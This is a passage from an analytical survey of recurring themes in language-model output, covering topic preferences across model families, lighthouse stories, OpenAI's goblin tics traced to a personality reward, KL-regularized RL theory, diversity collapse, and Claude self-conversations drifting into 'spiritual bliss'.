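| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama | 5 | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

A family "prefers" a subject here if it writes about it more often than the other families do, even if the subject is rare in its output. Religion, for example, accounted for fewer than one in twenty DeepSeek samples. Mathematics and programming were among the five most common categories in every family. The families also differed within a subject. When writing about programming, GPT-OSS usually wrote about algorithms, Llama and Qwen about Python, and DeepSeek about Fortran, a language from the 1950s.

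The difficulty ratings in the last column come from Claude 4.5 Opus, which sorted 31,732 mathematics and programming samples into four levels. GPT-OSS's samples were rated hardest in both subjects. Genre may explain part of the gap, because Claude's instructions placed competition and interview problems in the top level, and GPT-OSS's samples often contain algorithm puzzles of that kind. The ratings measure how hard the material is, so a sample can get an expert-level problem wrong and still be rated at that level. When Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the rating, GPT-OSS's samples still tended toward the upper levels, but the differences between model families were smaller.

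To compare individual models, Kwon and Zou used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their category shares. If P and Q are two models' shares and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the models have no category in common. Kwon and Zou report similarity as 1 minus the divergence. The two GPT-OSS models score 0.94, and the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B score 0.93. Models in the same family are generally about this similar, except for the two DeepSeek models. Models with a high score can still differ visibly. If two models wrote about only two subjects, and one split its samples 50–50 and the other 30–70, they would score 0.97.

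A simple classifier given only the embedding of one text identified the correct model family 80.4% of the time and the correct model 49.6% of the time. Always guessing Qwen would get the family right about 44% of the time, since seven of the sixteen models are Qwen.

### Checks on the labels, the map and the prompts

GPT-OSS-120B wrote one sixteenth of the samples and then labeled all of them. A model that produces so much code might also be more likely to label an ambiguous text as code. If it did so equally for every family, all the programming shares would be too high but their order would stay the same. A bias specific to its own family could change the order, for example if it labeled a half-finished algorithm from GPT-OSS as programming but a similar passage from Llama as education.

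Kwon and Zou therefore had Claude 4.5 Opus and a Gemini 2.5 model, neither from a family in the study, relabel 32,768 of the samples. With all three labelers, programming and mathematics together made up more than half of GPT-OSS's samples, and Llama had the smallest technical share. This largely removes the worry that the main result came from the original labeler, GPT-OSS-120B, favoring its own family.

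Individual labels are less reliable. All three labelers gave the same category to only 63.3% of samples, even after Kwon and Zou merged variants such as "sport" and "sports". Many disagreements were between medicine and biology or between computer science and mathematics, because one text can fit both subjects. A gap of 29 percentage points can remain despite that much disagreement, but a gap of one or two points between neighboring subjects might not. The labels also lack a solid human benchmark. Kwon and Zou labeled about 100 samples by hand, decided that people were too costly and unreliable for such varied material, and only roughly inspected about 200 machine labels.

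The choice of embedding model affects the map but not the percentages, because the labeler worked directly from the text. Kwon and Zou redrew the map with an embedding model derived from Llama, and each family's text was again densest around the same subjects. They also changed UMAP's number of neighbors from 5 to 8 to make the two maps easier to compare, so some of the resemblance comes from tuning.

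To test how much the choice of prompts mattered, they randomly split the 36 phrases in half ten times, with three phrases of each style in each half. The average divergence between halves ranged from 0.053 for Llama to 0.075 for GPT-OSS. The divergence between the two GPT-OSS models was 0.06, so switching to the other half of the phrases changed that family's subjects about as much as switching models did.

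Every half contained all six styles, so this test could not detect the effect of style, but style did matter. Mathematics and programming ranked at or near the top after conversational openers, invitations to reason and punctuation. Academic openings such as "The findings demonstrate", which leave the subject open but suggest a genre, led to more medicine and biology. The percentages in the table are averages over an equal mix of the six styles, and a different mix would give different numbers. The comparison between families is more reliable because every family received the same phrases.

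### What removing the chat template does

A chat template is the fixed text that chat software puts around a user's message. Special markers show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's reply should start, and a general instruction often comes first. Developers post-train models on conversations in this format, so the models learn to act as assistants when those markers are present.

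When "Let's think step by step." was inside a template, models often replied with a short question about what the user would like to think through. Without the template, a model receives only the phrase and continues it as it might continue any document, perhaps as a worked solution or a blog post. Kwon and Zou left the template out to see this wider range.

Kwon and Zou measured the effect in a separate experiment, in which fourteen models each answered "Write a metaphor about time." fifty times with the template and fifty times without. Most answers with the template described time as a river or a weaver, while those without it also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. They support this with a plot and examples instead of a count, but the same weights clearly produced two different sets of themes. The link between time and rivers depends partly on the format,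 so someone who saw only the chat answers might overestimate it. Anyone who claims that a chat model tends toward a theme therefore has to say whether the prompt included the template.

All sixteen models had gone through post-training, and leaving out the template doesn't change their weights. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a blog post from the company where Kwon and Zou work, therefore goes too far when it describes the method as a glimpse of what a model has learned "before alignment and prompting take over". Traces of the assistant show up in the degenerate samples. Phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appear in 27.8% of Qwen's loops and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, but only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. People write such phrases in emails too, but one GPT-OSS sample consists of an assistant's parting pleasantries repeated over and over.

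Bare text is also unusual input for a model whose latest training consisted of conversations, so some of these themes may reflect how a chat model handles an unfamiliar format. Giving the same 36 phrases to base models, which have had no post-training, would test this directly. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published base versions of several models in the study.

### Writing about law and answering questions about it

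Kwon and Zou write that topical preferences and difficulty levels capture a model's "knowledge space" as well as its propensity to write about certain subjects. The counts show only the propensity. Law accounts for less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's samples (fewer than about 64 of 32,000 texts), the lowest share of any family, yet Kwon and Zou note that GPT-OSS is not necessarily worse than the others on law benchmarks.

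They report no scores, and the benchmark paper they cite came out two years before GPT-OSS, so this is more an argument than a measurement. The argument is still a good one. The probability of a text can be split up in the same way as in a topic model:

p(text | prompt) = Σ p(topic | prompt) × p(text | topic, prompt)

The share of law samples estimates the first factor for one set of neutral prompts. When the prompt is a legal question, how well the model answers depends mostly on the second factor. If a user asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, the probability of a legal topic is close to 1, however small it was after "Actually,". A model could therefore write about law in only one of 500 samples and still answer legal questions well, or write about law constantly and answer them badly. The formula doesn't imply that the model picks a topic before it writes.

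Religion appears in fewer than about 16 of GPT-OSS's 32,000 samples, but this doesn't show that GPT-OSS can't answer questions about the Bible. To find out what a model knows, researchers have to ask it about the subject or probe its hidden states.

The study therefore supports claims about what the models tend to write, most strongly where the differences are largest. Given these phrases without a template, GPT-OSS writes about programming and mathematics far more often than the other three families do. The study does not show how the models encode these topics. GPT-OSS-120B grouped number theory and algebra under the label "mathematics", but the hidden states of the sixteen models may or may not group them.

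### The training-data explanation

Kwon and Zou hypothesize that Qwen writes exam questions because its developers trained it on a lot of multiple-choice data, and that mathematics and programming are common in every model family because training corpora contain so much of both. The developers have not released their training data, so outsiders cannot compare the share of exam questions in Qwen's corpus with the share in Llama's.

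Post-training could also make mathematics and programming more common in the output, because developers often train reasoning models on problems in those subjects, where a program can check the answers. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B writes about nearly the same mix of subjects as the ordinary version, which is evidence against a large effect. The same comparison is not possible for GPT-OSS because both of its models are reasoning models.

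Even a sample that looks copied from training data can be hard to interpret. One DeepSeek loop contained a mathematics question and solution, formatted as data from a conversation between a human and "gpt". Kwon and Zou point out that DeepSeek may have memorized a training example or invented a convincing imitation. A Llama sample is better evidence of memorization because it contained links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts that worked when they checked in January 2026, and a model is unlikely to produce such links by chance. Still, a memorized link shows only that some page was in the training data, while the hypothesis about topics concerns how common whole subjects were.

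### Definitions of words that don't exist

In the LessWrong post *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, mwatkins (2024) reported that many base models give similar and strangely specific answers when asked to define a term without being given one. The answers often describe a person who does not belong to some religion or other group.

The work began with GPT-J, an open base model whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. For each token in a prompt, the model first looks up an embedding vector with 4,096 numbers. Almost all the points in this space belong to no token, and *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), an earlier post by mwatkins, describes how to ask GPT-J about them:

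1. Average all the token vectors to find their center, the centroid.
2. Choose a random direction and move a set distance from the centroid.
3. Put the resulting vector where the word would go in "A typical definition of '…' is".
4. Let GPT-J complete the sentence.

At the centroid, GPT-J's output was "a person who is not a member of a group". Near a distance of 1, where almost all real tokens lie, the answers were mostly about members of groups, power and states of being. Between roughly 2 and 200, they included many small things, often round, flat or pointed, along with holes, animals, clergy and royal families. Beyond about 500, they returned to people in generic groups. The post tentatively describes this as a primitive ontology arranged in shells around the centroid. Its theme counts use keyword lists that mwatkins wrote after reading the answers, so they are better for suggesting this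 idea than for testing it.

Readers proposed that layer normalization was responsible. This step rescales vectors to a standard size before the model's layers use them, so direction matters much more than length. A point at distance r from the centroid c can be written as c + ru, where u is a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions u is almost certainly close to a right angle with c, which has a length of about 1.72. The cosine similarity between the point and the centroid is then roughly

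1.72 / √(1.72² + r²)

This comes to 0.86 at a distance of 1, 0.17 at 10 and 0.002 at 1,000. The shells might therefore reflect how much of the average token is left in the vector, which would not require concepts to be stored at particular distances.

The empty-string experiments complicated that explanation. A colleague of mwatkins who had access to the base model of GPT-4 asked it to define an empty string. The prompt contained only ordinary tokens, with no inserted vector. When the model always chose the most probable token, it produced "A person who is not a member of the clergy", which was also a frequent answer from GPT-J. With more random sampling, its definitions described small round pieces of metal, objects with holes through them and people outside one's own religion. Inserting vectors into fifteen other open base models from four families then produced many of the same answers.

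GPT-J's embedding geometry can't explain all of this, because other models' geometry can be quite different. In the raw results for *OpenLLaMa-3b*, the centroid lies only 0.18 from the origin, against 1.72 in GPT-J. Asked to define the centroid, OpenLLaMa-3b kept repeating "is a person who", but for the empty string it gave "a person who is a member of a group or organization". It gave the same definition in 22 of the 50 answers at a distance of 0.25. Clergy, holes and small round objects appeared at a distance of 1. At 50, most of its answers were about people, while GPT-J was still producing many small objects. Many of the same themes therefore appear in both models, but not at the same distances.

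According to mwatkins, the empty-string results rule out a central role for layer normalization. The results do show that the themes can appear without any misplaced vector, but geometry might still determine when a model treats an inserted vector as a word it can't identify, and something else might determine what it writes then.

The request for a definition is a likely cause of these themes. As mwatkins remarks, GPT-4's base model behaved like someone guessing the definition of a word they can't see or hear. Dictionaries define many nouns as a kind of person or a small object, so these are reasonable guesses. GPT-3's answers about "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in its training data, fit this explanation. For example, it defined "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture".

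Rewording the prompt to "According to the dictionary, '…' means" also changed about 90% of GPT-J's answers close to the centroid to "'to be' or 'to become'", although the answers farther out were much like the earlier ones. Comments under *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* suggest that sampling may account for some of the odd specificity. A model that always picks the likeliest next word can assemble a phrase that is rare as a whole. After "a person who is not a member of the", it has to name some organization, and a church is an obvious choice. Another commenter guessed that the non-members come from database queries, where an empty string can match everything or nothing, but had no explanation for the small round things.

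Base models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so they could share these habits even if their hidden states group concepts quite differently. Finding the same themes across models is evidence against a quirk of GPT-J, but it doesn't show that the models share an ontology. Researchers could test the dictionary explanation by using the unidentified word without asking for a definition. A reader of *Mapping the semantic void* suggested placing it in a story, as something a character sees or as a character's name. If group members and small round objects still appeared, dictionary conventions alone would not explain them.

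## Lighthouse stories and goblin metaphors: themes produced by post-training

Kwon and Zou could only guess how training had shaped the subjects their models wrote about, because the developers had not released the data. Researchers had more evidence in two investigations from spring 2026. In one, they searched a model's public training data for the source of its most common story. In the other, OpenAI examined its own reward signals to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. Both themes appear in single replies, unlike themes that develop over a conversation, as when Claude models talk to themselves.

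### A lighthouse in half the stories

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five plain requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and collected 1,000 answers per request from each model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small reasoning version of OLMo 3. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo 3, publishes the model's training data.

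Another model extracted first names, settings and professions from the 20,000 stories. Hamilton and Mimno picked out a core of 11 words from those that at least half of the models had used. They are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place, the lighthouse. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

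Hamilton and Mimno chose the words for how common they were in these stories, so almost any other collection would contain them less often. But only 0.09% of 272,600 stories that people posted to a Reddit writing forum mention a lighthouse, and the selection can't account for a gap that large.

The table gives rates per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 3 | Published novels | OLMo 3's post-training stories |
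|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

The models share a pool of words but use them at very different rates, so Hamilton and Mimno's report of little difference between the models is fair only as a description of the pool. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories and Mara in GPT's. Claude rarely used any of the three names, but it wrote about lighthouses more than the other models did, and 56% of its stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". A claim about a tendency in these stories therefore has to specify the model.

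*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of 20 models, also found that the overused names vary by model and language. When the known names were banned, the models overused new ones, which suggests that the overuse doesn't depend on anything special about "Elias".

A single choice can also produce several recurring words. A story titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret" will almost certainly include a lighthouse and a keeper. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures how many plausible next tokens a model has, using the exponential of its average entropy per token. A model choosing evenly among ten tokens at every step would score 10. Post-training sharply reduces this score early in a text, where a story's subject is often settled.

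### Searching the training data

The core words are much rarer in published fiction and web text than in the generated stories. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021, and 4.0 times per million in the part of OLMo 3's pretraining data that a classifier labeled as fiction.

The same classifier found 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, and 3,053 of them, just under 4%, contain a core word. The three names are more common there than in any of the other collections, but far less common than in the output. The fairest comparison is with OLMo's own writing, where "lighthouse" is 194 times as frequent as in these stories. OLMo therefore doesn't reproduce subjects in proportion to how often they occur in its training stories.

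Frequency in a narrower set of training examples could still explain the lighthouses. Much of the training fiction is fan fiction about existing characters, presumably because users asked for it, whereas "Write a story" doesn't specify characters or a plot. The relevant frequency is how often lighthouses appear in the training answers to similarly open requests. If there were only a few hundred such answers and half contained a lighthouse, OLMo could be imitating them faithfully.

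Core words become more common in the later stages of post-training. They appear in 3.0% of stories used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The share rises to 8.0% for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to 10.9% for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair, although DPO trains the model on the difference between the two.

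A study of the overall variety of OLMo 3's output points to an earlier stage, SFT. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from the base model and from checkpoints after each stage. Averaged over 15 tasks, the reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning during SFT and another 4% during DPO, then regained 4% during reinforcement learning. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the final model.

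The SFT examples for the reasoning version came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. OLMo may have inherited part of its narrowness from them, and perhaps part of its lighthouse theme. Hamilton and Mimno did not compare checkpoints or retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories. Since the checkpoints are public, someone could generate stories from each and count how many include lighthouses to see at which stage the theme appears.

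Hamilton and Mimno also fitted a 10-topic LDA model to the training stories. No topic corresponds to lighthouses, and the stories with core words are scattered across many topics, including fan fiction and toilet humor, with some concentration in generic fiction. With only 10 topics, a small minority of stories would be expected to scatter this way. Someone who used a topic model of the training data to predict OLMo's themes would therefore have missed the most obvious one.

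The topics included a good deal of adult content and many copyrighted characters. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training leads models to prefer the "safest" stories, but they don't test the idea and leave it for future work. It would help explain why OLMo avoids cartoon characters and crude jokes, but not why it writes about lighthouses in particular, since many other subjects are also harmless.

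In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) propose a different pressure, toward mass appeal. They argue that next-word prediction favors conventional writing and that rewards based on human ratings favor whatever most people like. Readers in their study compared ten prize-winning stories with versions GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. The readers generally enjoyed GPT-4o's versions more, and those who took kitsch to mean emotionally charged writing judged GPT-4o's story the kitschier one 85.1% of the time. Pressure toward mass appeal may explain why models write sentimental stories, but not why those stories so often involve a lighthouse, which is rare in published fiction.

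### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) has better evidence about cause, because the company could inspect its own training. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rate, so "goblin" may still have been rare.

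The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that goblin mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

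The instructions explain only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI later compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing those words. This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The answers with those words may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing only the word "goblin" and scoring the answer again would show how much the word itself affected the score.

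OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common during training in answers given with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which playful answers, some containing goblins, earn rewards, and developers reuse model-written answers as fine-tuning examples. It found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did.

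OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. These two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. Comparing two training runs that differed only in the Nerdy reward would be the cleanest test, but OpenAI does not describe such a comparison. Still, there is a strong case that post-training produced the theme, because the reward favored it, mentions rose during training, and they were concentrated under Nerdy.

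### How a reward multiplies a theme

GPT-5.4 didn't need to learn anything new about goblins to mention them more often. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually aims for high reward while keeping the model close to a reference model, typically the one it started from. For a given prompt, the objective is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the trained model's distribution over answers and π_ref is the reference model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of π/π_ref. It is 0 when the distributions match and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of drifting away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible distribution gives each answer y the probability

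π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. They read this as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

Suppose the reference model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, and an answer with a goblin receives 3β more reward than one without. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, the goblin answers have a weight of 0.01 × 20.1 = 0.201, against 0.99 for the rest. Their share becomes 0.201 / (0.201 + 0.99), or about 17%. A difference of 5β would raise their share to about 60%.

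If every goblin answer gets the same bonus, the relative probabilities among goblin answers stay the same, as do those among all other answers. An answer that the reference model would never give still has zero probability. The reward changes how often the theme appears without adding knowledge or new links between concepts.

A very small reward bonus can make a rare theme common. If a reference model mentioned lighthouses as rarely as the Reddit writers do, a bonus of about 7.1β would be enough to put them in half the trained model's stories. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) gives 0.001 as a commonly used β, which makes the bonus a reward difference of 0.007. The paper also shows that mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output onto a few answers, is often the correct solution to the objective, so even perfect training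 can produce it.

The formula treats every prompt separately, so goblins should have stayed as rare as before when the prompt lacked the Nerdy instructions and the answer therefore earned no bonus. In a real network, the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so training on some prompts changes the answers to others.

The formula also assumes that the network can reach the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it can't, a small β pushes training toward narrow distributions that earn high rewards, even if the ideal one is varied.

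The formula doesn't describe every stage of post-training. SFT uses example answers instead of a reward, and according to Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty. Reusing a model's answers as training examples can also compound the effect. If the model with 17% goblins became the reference for another round with the same bonus, the share would reach about 80%.

The reward may also favor whatever the reference model already writes most. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They call this typicality bias. If it adds α × log π_ref(y) to the reward, then among answers of equal merit

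π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

With γ = 5, a 60–40 split between two subjects becomes 88–12.

The names in OLMo's stories roughly fit this formula. "Elara" is 2.0 times as common as "Elias" in the training stories, and "Elias" is 2.4 times as common as "Mara". In OLMo's stories the ratios are 7.4 and 10.5, close to the 6.9 and 11.0 that come from raising the training ratios to the power 2.7. Two ratios are too few to establish the formula, and a low sampling temperature would have a similar effect. Typicality also doesn't easily explain the lighthouses, which are rare in ordinary text. It could amplify them only if the model already tended to write about them, for instance after fine-tuning on other models' stories.

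Researchers disagree about which part of post-training narrows output most. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute the narrowing to the KL penalty, which they say overweights majority opinions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward. Karouzos and colleagues find that the choice of training data changes when the narrowing occurs. These explanations could all be partly right.

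### How alike the models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best-known argument that different models converge on the same ideas. In its main example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" fifty times, and the paper describes the answers as forming just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and reanalyzed responses the original team had shared. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and 90.2% of the shared ones, while weavers appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%. The concentration is therefore real, but it consists of one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The description of two clusters came from a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, and in the repeat experiment such projections kept only 25–41%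 of the variation.

Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the paper's threshold for convergence, an embedding similarity above 0.8. Among answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of pairs exceeded it because they shared a subject and a format. The original responses still exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. The original study collected no human answers, so we can't tell from it how much more often models compare time to a river than people do.

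For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits are specific to one model family. For example, "plea" appears in 26–53% of poems by Gemma 3 models and in no more than 2% of any other model's. The rarer words are just as informative, since even the model with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words. A sample of a few dozen poems would have shown the repetition but not most of this range.

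### Getting the other answers back

If post-training has only made some answers more likely, a different prompt should recover the others. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers and their probabilities, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They reason that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution gets a typical distribution, which contains a range of jokes.

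In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. In one example, which began with the words "Without a goodbye,", three direct requests produced three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind the turntables.

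Zhang and colleagues also measured how the diversity of generated poems changed during the post-training of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the same model after DPO kept about 66.8% of the base model's score.

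The probabilities in verbalized sampling may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for all the answers it could give worked about as well as verbalized sampling, and sometimes better. In Zhang and colleagues' human ratings, asking for a plain list of jokes also gave most of the improvement.

Models show a related gap when asked to act at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%. They then had it simulate individual respondents to 100 opinion-survey questions. The combined answers were 0.46 away from the real results, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When they asked the model directly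 for the percentages, the distance fell to 0.22. The model had information about the range of opinion that its individual answers did not show.

Jang and colleagues also changed a base model's weights by adding varying amounts of the difference between them and the weights of its instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5, the average distance from the requested distributions was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. This links the narrowing to the post-training update, but not to any particular hidden state.

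Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning versions of OLMo from reasoning before they answered, and this did not restore variety. They did not try asking for several answers at once, so their experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that lost diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone".

Still, post-training can impair a model's abilities as well as change its default answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favor one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon gave the favored answer by default. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they no longer recognized which answer matched that side. Training them only on recognition questions restored much of this ability to answer from the other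 side and left the default mostly unchanged. The experiment used deliberately one-sided training, so ordinary post-training may do less damage.

### Whether hidden states narrow too

Neither Hamilton and Mimno nor OpenAI reports any analysis of activations. Their evidence supports tendency claims, and OpenAI's also supports a good explanation of where the tendency came from. The encoding and use claims remain open for both themes.

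OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics alongside goblins, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 may have an internal category of whimsical creatures that the reward strengthened, but the reward could also have made each word more likely separately, because each occurred in playful answers. The probe and steering tests for clocks and grief would also work for whimsical goblins and pigeons, using pigeons in ordinary articles about birds as a comparison.

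Studies of other behaviors show that post-training can change hidden states as well as text. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measures the distance between a model's average hidden states for examples with and without a concept, before and after training. Where supervised fine-tuning changed a model's behavior, it also changed the distance for the related concept. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers mostly preserved both the behavior and the distance.

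*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six post-training methods, including DPO, and found that each changed the model's internal features differently. The changes also depended on the base model and the layer. Even when hidden states keep concepts well apart, the output may not be varied. For example, a model that clearly separates lighthouses from bakeries could still write only about lighthouses.

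*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues more directly that the narrowing is internal, because a model's hidden states become confined to a small region as it generates text. This claim is about loops and loss of variety within one text, not the same story recurring across separate samples.

Two studies intervened on activations. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied activations from a post-trained model into its base model, which then favored the preferred answers more strongly. Most of the effect came from a narrow range of middle layers. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tried to reduce repetition by changing weights and by steering activations. On one task with sentence-length answers, steering reduced repetition within a model by 6.6% and similarity between models by 4.7%. Changing activations can therefore make output somewhat more varied, but a steering direction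 that increases variety in general doesn't show how a model represents lighthouses or goblins.

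## Claude models in conversation with themselves

Some themes, unlike the lighthouses and goblins that appear in single replies, take a whole conversation to develop. The best-known example comes from the Claude models. When researchers let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, the conversation usually drifted into mystical language about unity and silence. Anthropic, the models' developer, called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It described the pattern in May 2025 in the Claude 4 system card, a report on the models' tests published at release.

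### What two copies of Opus 4 wrote

Each copy of Claude received an open instruction such as "You have complete freedom", and each message became the other copy's next prompt. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages.

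The 90–100% figure covers only the talk about consciousness and existence. For the spiritual part, Anthropic says only "most" and gives no percentage. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites the card as showing that more than 90% of conversations went through the whole sequence, which is more than the card reports.

In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, which confirms how common the first theme was. Other averages are less representative. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the 3,000 total uses, and 83.5% of conversations had none.

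When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the language became spiritual. Sam Bowman of Anthropic similarly said in a 2025 interview with the magazine *Asterisk* (Bowman and Fish, in *Claude Finds God*) that the models reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude, and then move into bliss. The spiritual language may therefore depend partly on a setup that requires more messages after the conversation has reached its natural end.

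That can't be the only cause, because the pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where Opus 4 had a specific task or role. One conversation began with plans for a criminal network and ended in short lines modeled on Zen texts.

### The repeated test

In April 2026, Anthropic published a comparison across models in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers connected each model to a copy of itself for 200 conversations of 30 turns. The opening instruction varied in wording but always told the copies that they could act freely.

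| Model | Most common topic | Reported end state |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | consciousness (72%) | – |
| Opus 4.1 | consciousness | spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Opus 4.6 | whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | single emoji (57%) |
| Mythos Preview | uncertainty (50%) | circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The bliss ending did not appear in the 4.5 generation or later. Average emoji use ranged from 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

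Part of the change in topic may come from how the conversations were labeled. Mythos Preview's uncertainty is mostly about its own experience, and a typical conversation opens with one copy asking the other what its experience is like. The 2025 count included any discussion of the models' own nature, so it would probably have included many of these conversations. The 2026 count assigns each conversation one main topic, so it separates "uncertainty" from "consciousness". *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web summary of the card, puts the share for Opus 4 at roughly 35%, estimated from a chart. That is far below the 90–100% reported for the same model a year earlier, but the two figures measure different things.

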